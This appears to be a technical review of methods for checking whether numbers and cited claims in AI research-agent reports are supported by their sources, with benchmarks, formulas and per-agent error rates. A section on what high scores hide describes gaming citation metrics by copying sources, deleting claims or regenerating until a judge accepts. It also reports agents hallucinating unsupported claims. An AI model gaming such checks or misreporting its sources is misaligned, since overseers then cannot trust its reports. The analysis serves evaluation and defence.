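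Checking whether a number occurs somewhere in the files catches few errors of this kind. The check accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the researchers' development sample and 87% in a separate test sample. The files contain so many values that nearly any number matches one of them. When the researchers altered numbers by 7 units in the last decimal place, about 87% still matched a value in the files.

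Requiring citations reduces the problem. If the assembler writes "The trial lost 12% of its patients [R1]", code has to search only R1, and the check fails because 12% doesn't occur there. But the same sentence with the citation [R1, R2] would pass, even though the 12% in R2 is the rate for other trials. The more numbers a sub-result contains, the more often such false matches will happen.

### Using context and decoys

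The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also compares the words around each number. For a number in a sentence, it takes the surrounding 160 characters, and for a number in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then finds every matching value in the result files and collects the words in that value's label and file path. With C for the set of words around the claim and E for the set around the value in the file, the score is:

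score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

Suppose C is {encoder, mean, error, seeds} and E is {encoder, mean, error, test}. They share three of their five distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√5 · √4), or 0.67. If E were {baseline, timer, error, log}, the score would be 1 / (√7 · √4), or 0.19. Real sentences contain more words that don't match, so the researchers set the threshold at only 0.12.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and this match scored 0.38. Another paper reported an experimental result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

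A wrong number can still match a value with a suitable label by coincidence, especially in a file full of similar results. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper did not report. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, excluding 0.4583. The checker certifies a number only if its score reaches the threshold and is higher than the scores of all ten decoys.

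Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims. The last column gives the share of deliberately altered numbers that each rule accepted:

| Rule | Accepted | Traceable among these | Share of all traceable numbers | Altered numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 100% | 87.4% |
| Context score | 103 | 95 | 60% | 18.9% |
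| Context score and decoys | 85 | 78 | 49% | 1.3% |

Most of the reduction in misattribution comes from the context score, which raises precision from 76% to 92%. The decoys don't improve precision further, and they make the checker miss more traceable numbers. They do prevent a wrong number from passing because it happens to match a value with a suitable label. Such coincidences were rare in this sample but would matter if an agent invented results.

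The full checker's precision was 92% (78 of 85), with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. In the test sample alone, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. The researchers fixed the threshold before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned it to the labels. However, both labellers were on the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark.

The drawback is that the checker certifies only an estimated 23% of the numbers that are real claims. The researchers corrected this estimate because they had deliberately included many certified numbers in their samples.

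### What "not certified" means

In the test sample, 19 of the 31 numbers that the checker didn't certify were traceable, so a system that deleted every uncertified number would delete more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right value but scored it too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and most of its words concerned the others. In 18 cases, another value scored higher, and in the remaining 6, the decoys matched equally well.

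The difference between "not certified" and "false" also matters when comparing agents. Over 99 papers, the checker certified an average of 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but 8% to 17% from each of the other seven. The researchers conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, partly because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for one of these agents and for all the others combined. But they aimed for about 40% of the labelled numbers to be certified ones, whichever agent wrote the paper, which would tend to make those two rates similar anyway. Some of the gap in certification between agents could come from how clearly each agent labels its files.

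A language model can recover many of the numbers that the checker misses. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files. They compared it with the checker on 129 numbers that they hadn't used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable:

| Method | Accepted | Traceable among these | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% |
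| Model | 102 | 91 | 89% |
| Both agree | 52 | 51 | 98% |

The model found nearly all the traceable numbers but accepted real values in the wrong place more often than the checker did. Of the 53 unsupported numbers among the 211 labelled, the model accepted 19 and the checker accepted 7. Requiring both to agree removed five of the checker's six mistakes in the table without losing any of its correct answers.

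Of the 50 numbers that only the model accepted, 40 were traceable. That is too many to throw away, but an error rate of one in five is too high to accept them without review. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for a person to review.

They also expect that most of these misattributions would disappear if agents inserted values from their result files instead of retyping them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' placeholders work this way, although a model can occasionally pick the wrong field.

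## Checking whether the cited text supports the claim

S4 ("The result has been confirmed") passes every check that code can run, because R3 exists and contains the quoted span. To reject S4, a checker has to compare the meaning of the claim with that of the cited text. In this comparison, called an entailment test, a judge decides whether the cited text (the premise) supports the claim (the hypothesis). The judge can be a person, a model trained only for this task, or a general-purpose language model given instructions.

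### From a human judgment to a formula

Rashkin and colleagues' framework, AIS ("attributable to identified sources"), needs a trained person to judge, for every statement, whether a reader would affirm "According to P, s". *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated version called AutoAIS, which replaces the person with a natural language inference (NLI) model. An NLI model learns from pairs of texts to decide whether one follows from the other.

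*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) extended this to long answers with several citations. Its benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions. A model answers each question from 100-word passages and can cite up to three of them per statement, which is usually a sentence. TRUE, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, checks whether the cited passages support the statement.

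Let φ(premise, hypothesis) be 1 if the judge finds that the premise entails the hypothesis, and 0 if not. For a statement s that cites the set of texts C, ALCE defines recall as:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The judge reads all the texts in C joined into one, so they can jointly support the statement. Citation recall is the average over all statements.

Precision applies to each citation separately. A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without c:

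φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations. The recall condition is needed because if the cited texts together don't support the statement, removing one can't show whether it contributed.

### Scoring the trial report

A judge that accepts simple arithmetic, and reads S3 in its expanded form, would score the five statements as follows:

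| Statement | Cited | Supported by the cited texts together? | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: 412 patients enrolled | R1 | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| S2: about 7.5% withdrew | R1 | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| S3: below the usual 12% | R1, R2 | Yes | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| S4: result confirmed | R3 | No, R3 contradicts it | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| S5: approved in Europe | None | No | 0 | No citations |

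Citation recall is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 3/5. There are also five citations, so citation precision is (1 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 5 = 4/5.

Only S3 requires the full definition of precision. Neither R1 nor R2 supports it alone, but removing either would leave it unsupported, so neither is irrelevant. If S1 had cited R2 as well as R1, the extra citation would be irrelevant and precision would fall to 4/6.

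These results depend heavily on the judge. A judge that couldn't divide 31 by 412 would reject S2 and S3, and both scores would drop to 1/5. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't cover mathematical reasoning. *ThinknCheck* (2026) addresses this weakness with small verification models that write a short rationale before their verdict, and with a test set of claims adapted from school mathematics problems. If a pipeline stores the calculation, code can do the division instead of the judge.

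The definition of precision can also reject two citations because they contain the same information, as Qian and colleagues point out. This flaw matters when several agents find the same thing. Suppose again that R4 also gives 12% as the usual withdrawal rate, and that S3 cites R1, R2 and R4. R2 can't support S3 alone, and R1 and R4 support it without R2, so R2 counts as irrelevant. R4 counts as irrelevant for the same reason. Adding a second source for the 12% therefore cuts the precision of the whole report from 4/5 to 3/6.

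Their alternative accepts a citation if it supports the statement alone, or if it completes the support when combined with some other citations that are insufficient without it. R2 and R4 each complete the support when combined with R1, so precision would be 5/6. For the same GPT-3.5 answers to one set of questions, the new definition raised precision from 24.9% to 47.2%.

As Qian and colleagues describe it, the new definition should never reject a citation that ALCE accepts. Yet on another dataset, precision was lower under the new definition for all six models they had fine-tuned, for example falling from 79.8% to 75.9% for Llama 2 7B. Their program may have applied a stricter rule than the one in their text.

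### Choices that change the score

ALCE scores whole sentences, so recall depends on how the assembler divides the same content into sentences. Merging S4 and S5 into "The result has been confirmed, and the drug is approved in Europe [R3]" would turn two failures into one and raise recall from 3/5 to 3/4. Dividing S3 into three claims instead (the trial's rate is 7.5%, the usual rate is 12%, and the first is lower) would turn one success into three and raise recall from 3/5 to 5/7.

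Splitting text into claims requires a model, which can make mistakes. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared automatic splitting with experts' annotations in *DEER*, a benchmark for research agents that write expert reports. In the configuration they chose, GPT-5-mini captured 91% of the experts' claims but extracted 5.2 claims per paragraph to the experts' 7.2, presumably because it combined some of them. Missed claims are never checked, and a combined claim fails if any part of it lacks support.

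Writers also don't repeat a citation after every sentence. In an example from DEER, one sentence cites a source for solar cells with efficiencies above 45%. The next explains "this dramatic increase" by the layering of materials and has no citation. DEER asks a model which earlier sentences a statement depends on and adds their citations to its own. With C(s) for the citations of sentence s and R(s) for the earlier sentences it depends on, the texts to check are:

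V(s) = C(s) ∪ the citations of every sentence in R(s)

If S3 had cited only R2, this rule would have linked "This" to S2 and added R1 from S2, and S3 would have passed. Han and colleagues argue that a wrongly identified dependency does little harm, because a claim passes only if the judge finds support in the added text. A missed dependency does more harm because it can make a supported claim fail.

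DEER checks claims that have their own citation or inherit one, but it does not send claims without a recoverable source to the judge. S5 would not be sent, and neither is the statement in DEER's example that solar panels can withstand a hurricane. A system that uses this method has to count such claims separately, or its score will leave out the least supported statements.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, which accepts support for a sentence from the citations of any sentence within a fixed distance before or after it. This is reasonable for the task it tests, writing the related-work section of a research paper, but it also lets misplaced citations pass. If S1 cited R2 by mistake and S2 cited R1, S1 would pass because S2 is nearby. A reader would still find the evidence, but someone who later withdrew everything based on R1 would miss S1.

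Patel and colleagues also treat the user's description of the paper in the request as if every sentence cited it. An equivalent rule for an assembler would accept the word "promising" if the user had called the drug promising, whatever the agents found.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score a citation that supports only part of a sentence. In "The maker funded the trial, and the result has been confirmed [R3]", R3 supports the first claim, but the second is wrong. ALCE gives the citation a precision of 0 because the whole sentence isn't supported. DeepScholar-Bench gives it a precision of 1 because R3 supports at least one claim, though the sentence fails the benchmark's separate test of whether all its claims are supported.

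*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale used in TREC, an annual series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A sentence gets 1 if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial and 0 if there is none. To save money, the judges read only the first text that each sentence cites. For S3 they would read R1 but not R2, so they would give it 0.5 even though its citations fully support it.

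The same five statements therefore get quite different scores:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 60% | 80% |
| ALCE with a judge that can't do arithmetic | 20% | 20% |
| Qian and colleagues | 75% | 80% |
| TREC, first citation only | 50% | 62.5% |

The 75% comes from a rule that Qian and colleagues introduced so that common knowledge and connecting sentences wouldn't need citations. The rule leaves out any uncited statement that none of the supplied texts supports. It therefore exempts S5, the one statement that the assembler seems to have added by itself. An assembler that labels its connecting sentences doesn't need this rule.

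The checker also has to choose which text to use as the premise. Comparing S1 with R1 tests only the assembler's work. Comparing S1 directly with D1, the published report of the trial, would also catch the agent's mistakes but wouldn't show whether the agent or the assembler had made a given error. Testing R1 against D1 and then S1 against R1 shows where the error was made and usually gives the judge a short premise for the second test.

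Gao and colleagues found some evidence that summaries make citing harder. When ChatGPT received summaries of ten passages instead of the full text of five, its answers to one set of questions contained more of the correct facts, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 68.9% and precision from 72.5% to 61.8%. The summaries may not account for the whole drop, because the number of passages also changed. On another set of questions, citation recall and precision both rose.

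Long source documents create a different difficulty because a pipeline often gives the judge only selected passages. In DEER, GPT-5-mini's verdicts scored an F1 of 91.6 against experts' labels when it received the full evidence and 87.3 when it received only passages picked by a retriever. The retriever cut the cost by nearly three quarters, and Han and colleagues accepted the lower score.

### How well judges agree with people

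Two judges can often agree by chance, particularly if one answer is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. ALCE's automatic judge, TRUE, matched human judgments on 85.1% of recall decisions (κ = 0.698) and 77.6% of precision decisions (κ = 0.525). Agreement on precision is probably lower partly because people could accept partial support from a single citation, while TRUE could output only yes or no.

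Thakur and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using answers from 45 systems in the 2024 TREC evaluation. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o each labeled the support as full, partial or none. They agreed on 56% of the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that the assessors judged from scratch. The published totals for each label imply chance agreement of about 34%, so κ is about 0.33.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It labeled 18% of pairs "no support", compared with their 35%, and often chose "partial support" where they chose "no support". The scale may contribute to such disagreements because it has no label for contradiction. "No support" means that the passage is completely irrelevant, which doesn't describe the relation between R3 and S4.

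On another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. They may have just accepted the model's suggestion, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more accurate. The two groups of pairs also came from different topics.

The researchers had another person judge 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original assessors without seeing either label. This person agreed with GPT-4o in about half the cases and with the original assessor in about a third. Some of the assessors' mistakes were simple oversights. One assessor found no support for the statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. GPT-4o's mistakes included overlooking the end of a sentence and confusing police with security specialists.

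The second judgment suggests that human labels contain many errors, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't always wrong. But a single person made that judgment, and it covers only cases in which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so it can't be used to estimate GPT-4o's accuracy on all claims.

Agreement was much better when the researchers ranked whole systems by their average scores. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other, was above 0.79. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B, whose scores closely followed people's for whole systems but varied more on individual topics.

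Rankings are an easier test because errors on individual sentences partly cancel out. An assembler pipeline has to decide whether to keep S4 or send it back, so it depends on agreement about single claims, where the results were weaker.

A general language model can read several pieces of evidence together, while many small NLI models learned from single sentences. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, compared the two on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. Each model received the five most relevant sentences from the source and had to answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence". The researchers also tested a cautious combination, which gave a verdict only if the NLI model and the language model agreed and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". The scores are macro-F1, the average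 of the F1 scores for the three answers:

| Language model | Alone | Combined with the NLI model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The NLI model alone scored 0.32, but the way the researchers used it explains much of that. It judged each sentence separately. They then added up its probabilities for entailment and contradiction, weighted by relevance, and ignored its probability that a sentence was neutral. The share for entailment was:

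P(support) = entailment / (entailment + contradiction)

The system answered "support" if this share was at least 0.52, and "contradict" if the corresponding share for contradiction was at least 0.52. Because the two shares add up to 1, it could answer "not enough evidence" only when both were between 0.48 and 0.52. Suppose all five sentences were irrelevant and the model gave each a 2% chance of entailment and a 1% chance of contradiction. The share would be 0.67, and the claim would count as supported. "Not enough evidence" was the right answer for half of the claims in the benchmark, but for none of the claims used to choose the threshold.

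The result is therefore more a warning about thresholds than a fair comparison of the two kinds of model. It also doesn't rule out combining judges. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found that combining judges often overturned correct verdicts, but macro-F1 penalises missed claims as well as wrong ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' combined checker for numbers, for example, gained precision by accepting fewer claims.

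A larger language model isn't always a better judge. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters answered "not enough information" for 59 of 105 claims that human annotators considered supported. In one case, the evidence identified the event but didn't mention the names in the claim. The annotators and a 9-billion-parameter model accepted the claim. The larger model rejected it, and arguably followed its instructions better, because the instructions required evidence for the whole claim. A builder who wants strict checking might prefer the larger model, but it would probably reject many claims that readers would accept.

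Average accuracy can also hide differences between kinds of claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had six language models check 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. The models were checking facts against web sources, which differs slightly from checking citations. Still, an assembler's main conclusions may be harder to check than its background details, which usually outnumber them.

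### Why many alarms are false

Suppose a report contains 200 claims, of which 20 are unsupported, and the judge is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It flags 18 of the 20 unsupported claims. It also wrongly flags 18 of the 180 supported claims, so half of its 36 flags are wrong.

The share of false alarms depends on how many claims are unsupported in the first place:

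| Unsupported claims out of 200 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 14 | 79% |
| 20 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 16% |

As the assembler makes fewer unsupported claims, a larger share of the judge's alarms are false, even though the judge hasn't changed. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge, because if 20 of 200 claims are unsupported, a judge that accepts every claim is right 90% of the time. The judge's builder should report separate error rates for supported and unsupported claims.

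Having a person read the flagged claims makes more sense than deleting them all, because 18 of the 36 are supported. The reader would check 36 claims instead of 200 and could find 18 of the 20 unsupported ones. The other 2 would be among the 164 unflagged claims, an error rate of about 1.2%.

The judge's total is also misleading. It accepts 164 of 200 claims, so it reports a support rate of 82%, although the true rate is 90%. If both error rates are known, the total can be corrected:

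true rate = (reported rate − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9

The 0.1 is the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, and the 0.9 is the share of supported claims that it accepts. The correction improves a comparison between two assemblers but doesn't identify which claims the judge got wrong.

A second judge could help if it made different mistakes from the first. If their errors were independent and the system flagged a claim only when both judges marked it as unsupported, it would flag about 16 of the 20 unsupported claims and fewer than 2 of the 180 supported ones. If both judges always made the same mistakes, adding the second would not change the results.

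### What a high score can hide

An assembler can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying a source. Gao and colleagues got such scores by using the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and again by using only its first two sentences. The benchmark caught both with measures unrelated to citations, because the full result was unnaturally long and the two sentences left out too much of the correct answer.

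Better answers can also have worse citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that mostly ask how or why, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the reference claims when it answered from memory and 12.0% when it answered from passages. For the answers from memory, a program attached the most similar passage to each sentence afterwards. Citation recall was 15.5% for those answers and 51.1% for the answers from passages.

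Removing claims raises the scores as effectively as copying does. If the assembler deletes S4 and S5, recall becomes 3/3 and precision 4/4. This improves the report because neither statement had support. But the assembler could also delete S2 and S3, keeping only the number of patients, and the scores would still be perfect even though the report would be much less useful.

Citing every source for every statement works less well under ALCE than under benchmarks that don't check every citation. If every statement in the trial report cited R1, R2 and R3, ALCE recall would stay at 3/5, but only 4 of the 15 citations would count. In TREC 2024, systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the judges read only the first, so any others had no effect on the score.

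Scores also become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its output. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but people's ratings rose by only 4.6 points. On another set, the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and people's ratings by 8.9. The selection improved the citations but also favoured answers that the judge had wrongly accepted. A system that revises claims until a judge accepts them has the same bias, so a different judge or a person should do the final evaluation.

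A second language model's approval is weak confirmation that the cited text supports a claim, because the second model may share the first one's errors. In Thakur and colleagues' sample of disagreements, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.60 on the pairs judged from scratch), while the independent human judge agreed with GPT-4o much less (κ = 0.29). Both models rated about half of the pairs as "partial support".

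*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a test that deliberately withheld the relevant evidence. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The supplied texts belonged to other claims, and one mentioned a prank website called React 365. Two agents cited that text as refuting the claim, and a third, which audited their findings, agreed. A rule in the surrounding code then blocked the finding because of a missing time period, which was unrelated to the mistake.

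Clearer instructions don't necessarily solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the grading criteria without using human labels made model judges agree more with one another but not with people. Expert knowledge seems to help more. When Han and colleagues gave five model judges task-specific guidance written by experts, the judges' ratings of overall report quality agreed better with one another and with human ratings. Both results are about grading quality, not citation support, but they suggest that a builder should calibrate a judge on examples that people have labelled.

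### The reverse test for omissions

Citation recall and precision start from the statements in the report, so they can't detect anything missing from it. The maker's funding of the trial is in R3, but no statement mentions it. To find such omissions, a checker can exchange the premise and the hypothesis. The whole report becomes the premise, and each important claim in the sub-results becomes a hypothesis:

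coverage = important claims that the report entails / all important claims in the sub-results

The result for the trial report, if all five claims in the sub-results count as important, is:

| Claim in the sub-results | Entailed by the report? |
|---|---|
| R1.1: the trial enrolled 412 patients | Yes, by S1 |
| R1.2: 31 patients withdrew | Yes, by S1 and S2 together |
| R2.1: comparable trials lose 12% | Yes, by S3 |
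| R3.1: the maker funded the trial | No |
| R3.2: the result has not been replicated | No, S4 contradicts it |

R1.2 passes because 31 is the only number of patients out of 412 that rounds to 7.5%, although a strict judge might reject it. Coverage is 3/5 and stays there if the assembler deletes S4 and S5, even though citation recall and precision both rise to 100%.

A list of uncited claims, which code can produce without a judge, would miss R3.2 because S4 cites it while stating the opposite.

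Several benchmarks already use this approach, mostly with a different source for the important claims. ALCE has a model derive three short claims from a reference answer and tests whether the output entails them. DeepScholar-Bench takes essential facts, called nuggets, from a researcher's related-work section. Someone building an assembler has no such reference text, because the question is new. TREC's 2025 evaluation is closer to this situation because it collects nuggets from the relevant documents and classifies each one as vital or merely useful.

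The classification matters because a short report has to leave some claims out. If only R1.1, R3.1 and R3.2 are vital, coverage falls to 1/3 and the missing caveats are harder to overlook. The assembler shouldn't decide which claims are vital, because it could label the ones it omitted as not vital. Each agent could mark its most important findings, or a separate model could do it before the assembler starts writing. In TREC, several models propose and classify the nuggets, and people then edit them.

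Model judges seem to be too generous in this direction. In the 2025 TREC results, people and GPT-4.1 both checked the answers in 20 submissions against the same edited nuggets, and GPT-4.1 gave every submission a higher score for vital nuggets than people did. People judged that their top-ranked submission covered 39% of these nuggets, while GPT-4.1 judged that it covered 48%. An automatic reverse test will therefore probably miss some omissions, although Upadhyay and colleagues found that the two sets of scores were strongly correlated.

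People also disagree about whether a text states something. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product, reports that experts' agreement on this question was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The evaluators had decided beforehand not to call any model judge adequate unless the experts' agreement was at least 0.80, so they gave no verdict on the two they tested. Explicit facts such as the maker's funding should be easier to judge than whether "early results are encouraging" conveys that nobody has replicated the trial.

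A report that included every sub-result in full would pass both the reverse test and the citation checks, so the assembler also needs a length limit. TREC allows 400 words. Under such a limit, the assembler has to cut something less important to make room for a missing caveat. If the checker returns R3.1 as missing, the assembler can add "The maker funded the trial [R3]", and the judge then tests that sentence against R3 like any other.

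The reverse test covers only what the agents returned. If R3 had left out the funding, the report could have full coverage without mentioning it. To catch that omission, a checker would have to repeat the test one step earlier, with R3 as the premise and the important claims in its source document as the hypotheses. This takes much more work, because a source document can contain hundreds of claims and an agent is supposed to leave most of them out.

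## Where citation errors arise in running research systems

In two studies of deep research agents, the share of leading systems' citations that passed a check for whether the source supported the claim ranged from 39% to 90%, partly because the tests differed.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, tested four early commercial products on 100 research tasks in 22 fields. A language model pairs each statement in a report with the web address it cites and merges pairs that take the same fact from the same page. A program fetches the page, and the model decides whether it supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, and effective citations are the pairs that pass, averaged per task:

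| Product | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.24% | 31.26 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.59% | 8.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.44% | 111.21 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.96% | 40.79 |

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 newer models as research agents with web search. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. However, the share of citations whose page supported the facts in the sentence ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers drew on 130 questions, but every reported success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

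Both tests check each page separately. If the sub-results in the trial example were web pages, the report would contain five statement-page pairs. The pairs for S1 and S2 would pass, and the pair for S4 would fail. S3 needs both R1 and R2 to support it, so both of its pairs would fail. The score would be 2/5, or 40%, although ALCE's citation precision for the same report was 80%.

The score also depends on how sentences are paired with citations. Onweller and colleagues' program pairs a citation at the end of a passage with every uncited sentence before it. If S5 ("The drug is approved in Europe") came just before S4, it would be paired with the citation to R3 and fail, lowering the score to 2/6.

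Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which would also affect an assembler that receives the results of many searches at once. But the drop could also occur because reports based on more searching contain more specific claims, which are harder to support. The results don't include the number of citations used to calculate each percentage.

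*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, scores reports against lists of criteria that experts helped to write. Each of its 100 tasks has about 39 criteria, of which about 5 concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the right primary sources. For the drug trial, a criterion might be that the report cites the published trial report. S1 could meet it even if every other citation was wrong. The overall score is:

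score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Some criteria have negative weights, for faults such as unsupported claims, and the score can't go below 0 or above 100%. Perplexity's product came first with 70.5%, ahead of Gemini Deep Research with 59.0% and OpenAI's o3 deep research model with 52.1%. Perplexity had sent tasks back for revision when its product scored above 90%, which should have put the product at a disadvantage, but the company was still testing its own product.

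OpenAI's systems scored 78% in the first test, 39% to 59% in the second and 52% or less in the third. The lower scores don't show that their citations got worse, because the tests used different models, tasks and judges, and *DRACO*'s figure mostly measures things other than citations. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also warns that comparisons across benchmarks have to account for settings, model versions and definitions.

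A system that cites nothing can also avoid failing a citation check. *DREAM* (2026) gave two open-source research systems citation scores of only 4.78 and 1.03, mainly because they rarely attached sources to claims. One of them, Smolagents Open Deep Research, still scored highest of the three systems tested for factuality and writing quality.

None of these scores identifies the agent that made the error. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to source reliability. Hirsch and colleagues' study covers all of that chain except source reliability, and attributes each error to an agent.

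### Testing one agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues studied AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on Du and colleagues' benchmark in May 2026. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes and an orchestrator produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report. In MS-Agent, a separate reporter drafts the report chapter by chapter and the orchestrator edits it.

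The test compares each sentence only with what its writer received, so an agent that accurately repeats a false note has made no error. The agent has to stay faithful to its inputs, pass on their citations and avoid any input that has none. GPT-5 mini acts as the judge in a test with five steps:

1. The judge copies every span in the inputs that supports the sentence. Code confirms that the spans occur verbatim, and the judge confirms that together they support the sentence. If the inputs don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
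2. The judge identifies the citations that belong to each span, including any that appear elsewhere in the paragraph.
3. Code removes the spans that have no citation. If the remaining spans don't support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
4. The judge identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. Code keeps only the spans whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

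With C(σ) for the citations of a span σ and C(s) for those of the sentence s, the spans that remain in the last step are:

{σ : C(σ) ≠ ∅ and C(σ) ⊆ C(s)}

In the trial example, suppose that R1, R2 and R3 cite the documents D1, D2 and D3, and that the assembler passes these citations on:

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S1, citing D1 | Correct | R1 supports it and cites D1 |
| S1, if R1 cited no document | Reliance on uncited input | The only support has no citation |
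| S1, with no citation | Uncited output | The assembler dropped D1 |
| S3, citing only D1 | Insufficient citations | The 12% comes from R2, which cites D2 |
| S4, citing D3 | Hallucination | R3 contradicts it |
| S5, with no citation | Hallucination | No sub-result supports it |

S5 has no citation either, but the test stops at the first error it finds.

The last step can be too strict, because it discards a span that cites both D1 and D5 if the assembler cites only D1, even when D1 alone supports the sentence. The entailment test can be too lenient. Its instructions define "fully supported" as support for most of the information in the statement, so a small invented detail could pass.

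To validate the method, two people independently labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q's final reports. They agreed well (κ = 0.71), and a third person settled their disagreements. The method gave exactly the same label as people in 76% of cases (κ = 0.62) and found the same supporting sentences in 75%. With only 50 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from about 63% to 86%. The validation doesn't cover researchers' notes or the other two systems.

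### Error rates by agent

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 English tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task, leaving out sentences that didn't need a citation. For verbatim snippets, they tested only whether the source page supported the whole excerpt. The share of sampled sentences or snippets with a mistake was:

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
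| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Reporter | None | 61.6% | None |
| Planner | 22.0% | None | None |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |

The planner's rate leaves out missing citations because AI-Q's plans aren't designed to have them.

In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes and 79% of the researchers'. Multiplying these shares by the error rates implies that about 10% of the orchestrator's sentences and 56% of the researchers' contained hallucinations. The notes the orchestrator receives are therefore often less reliable than the text it writes from them.

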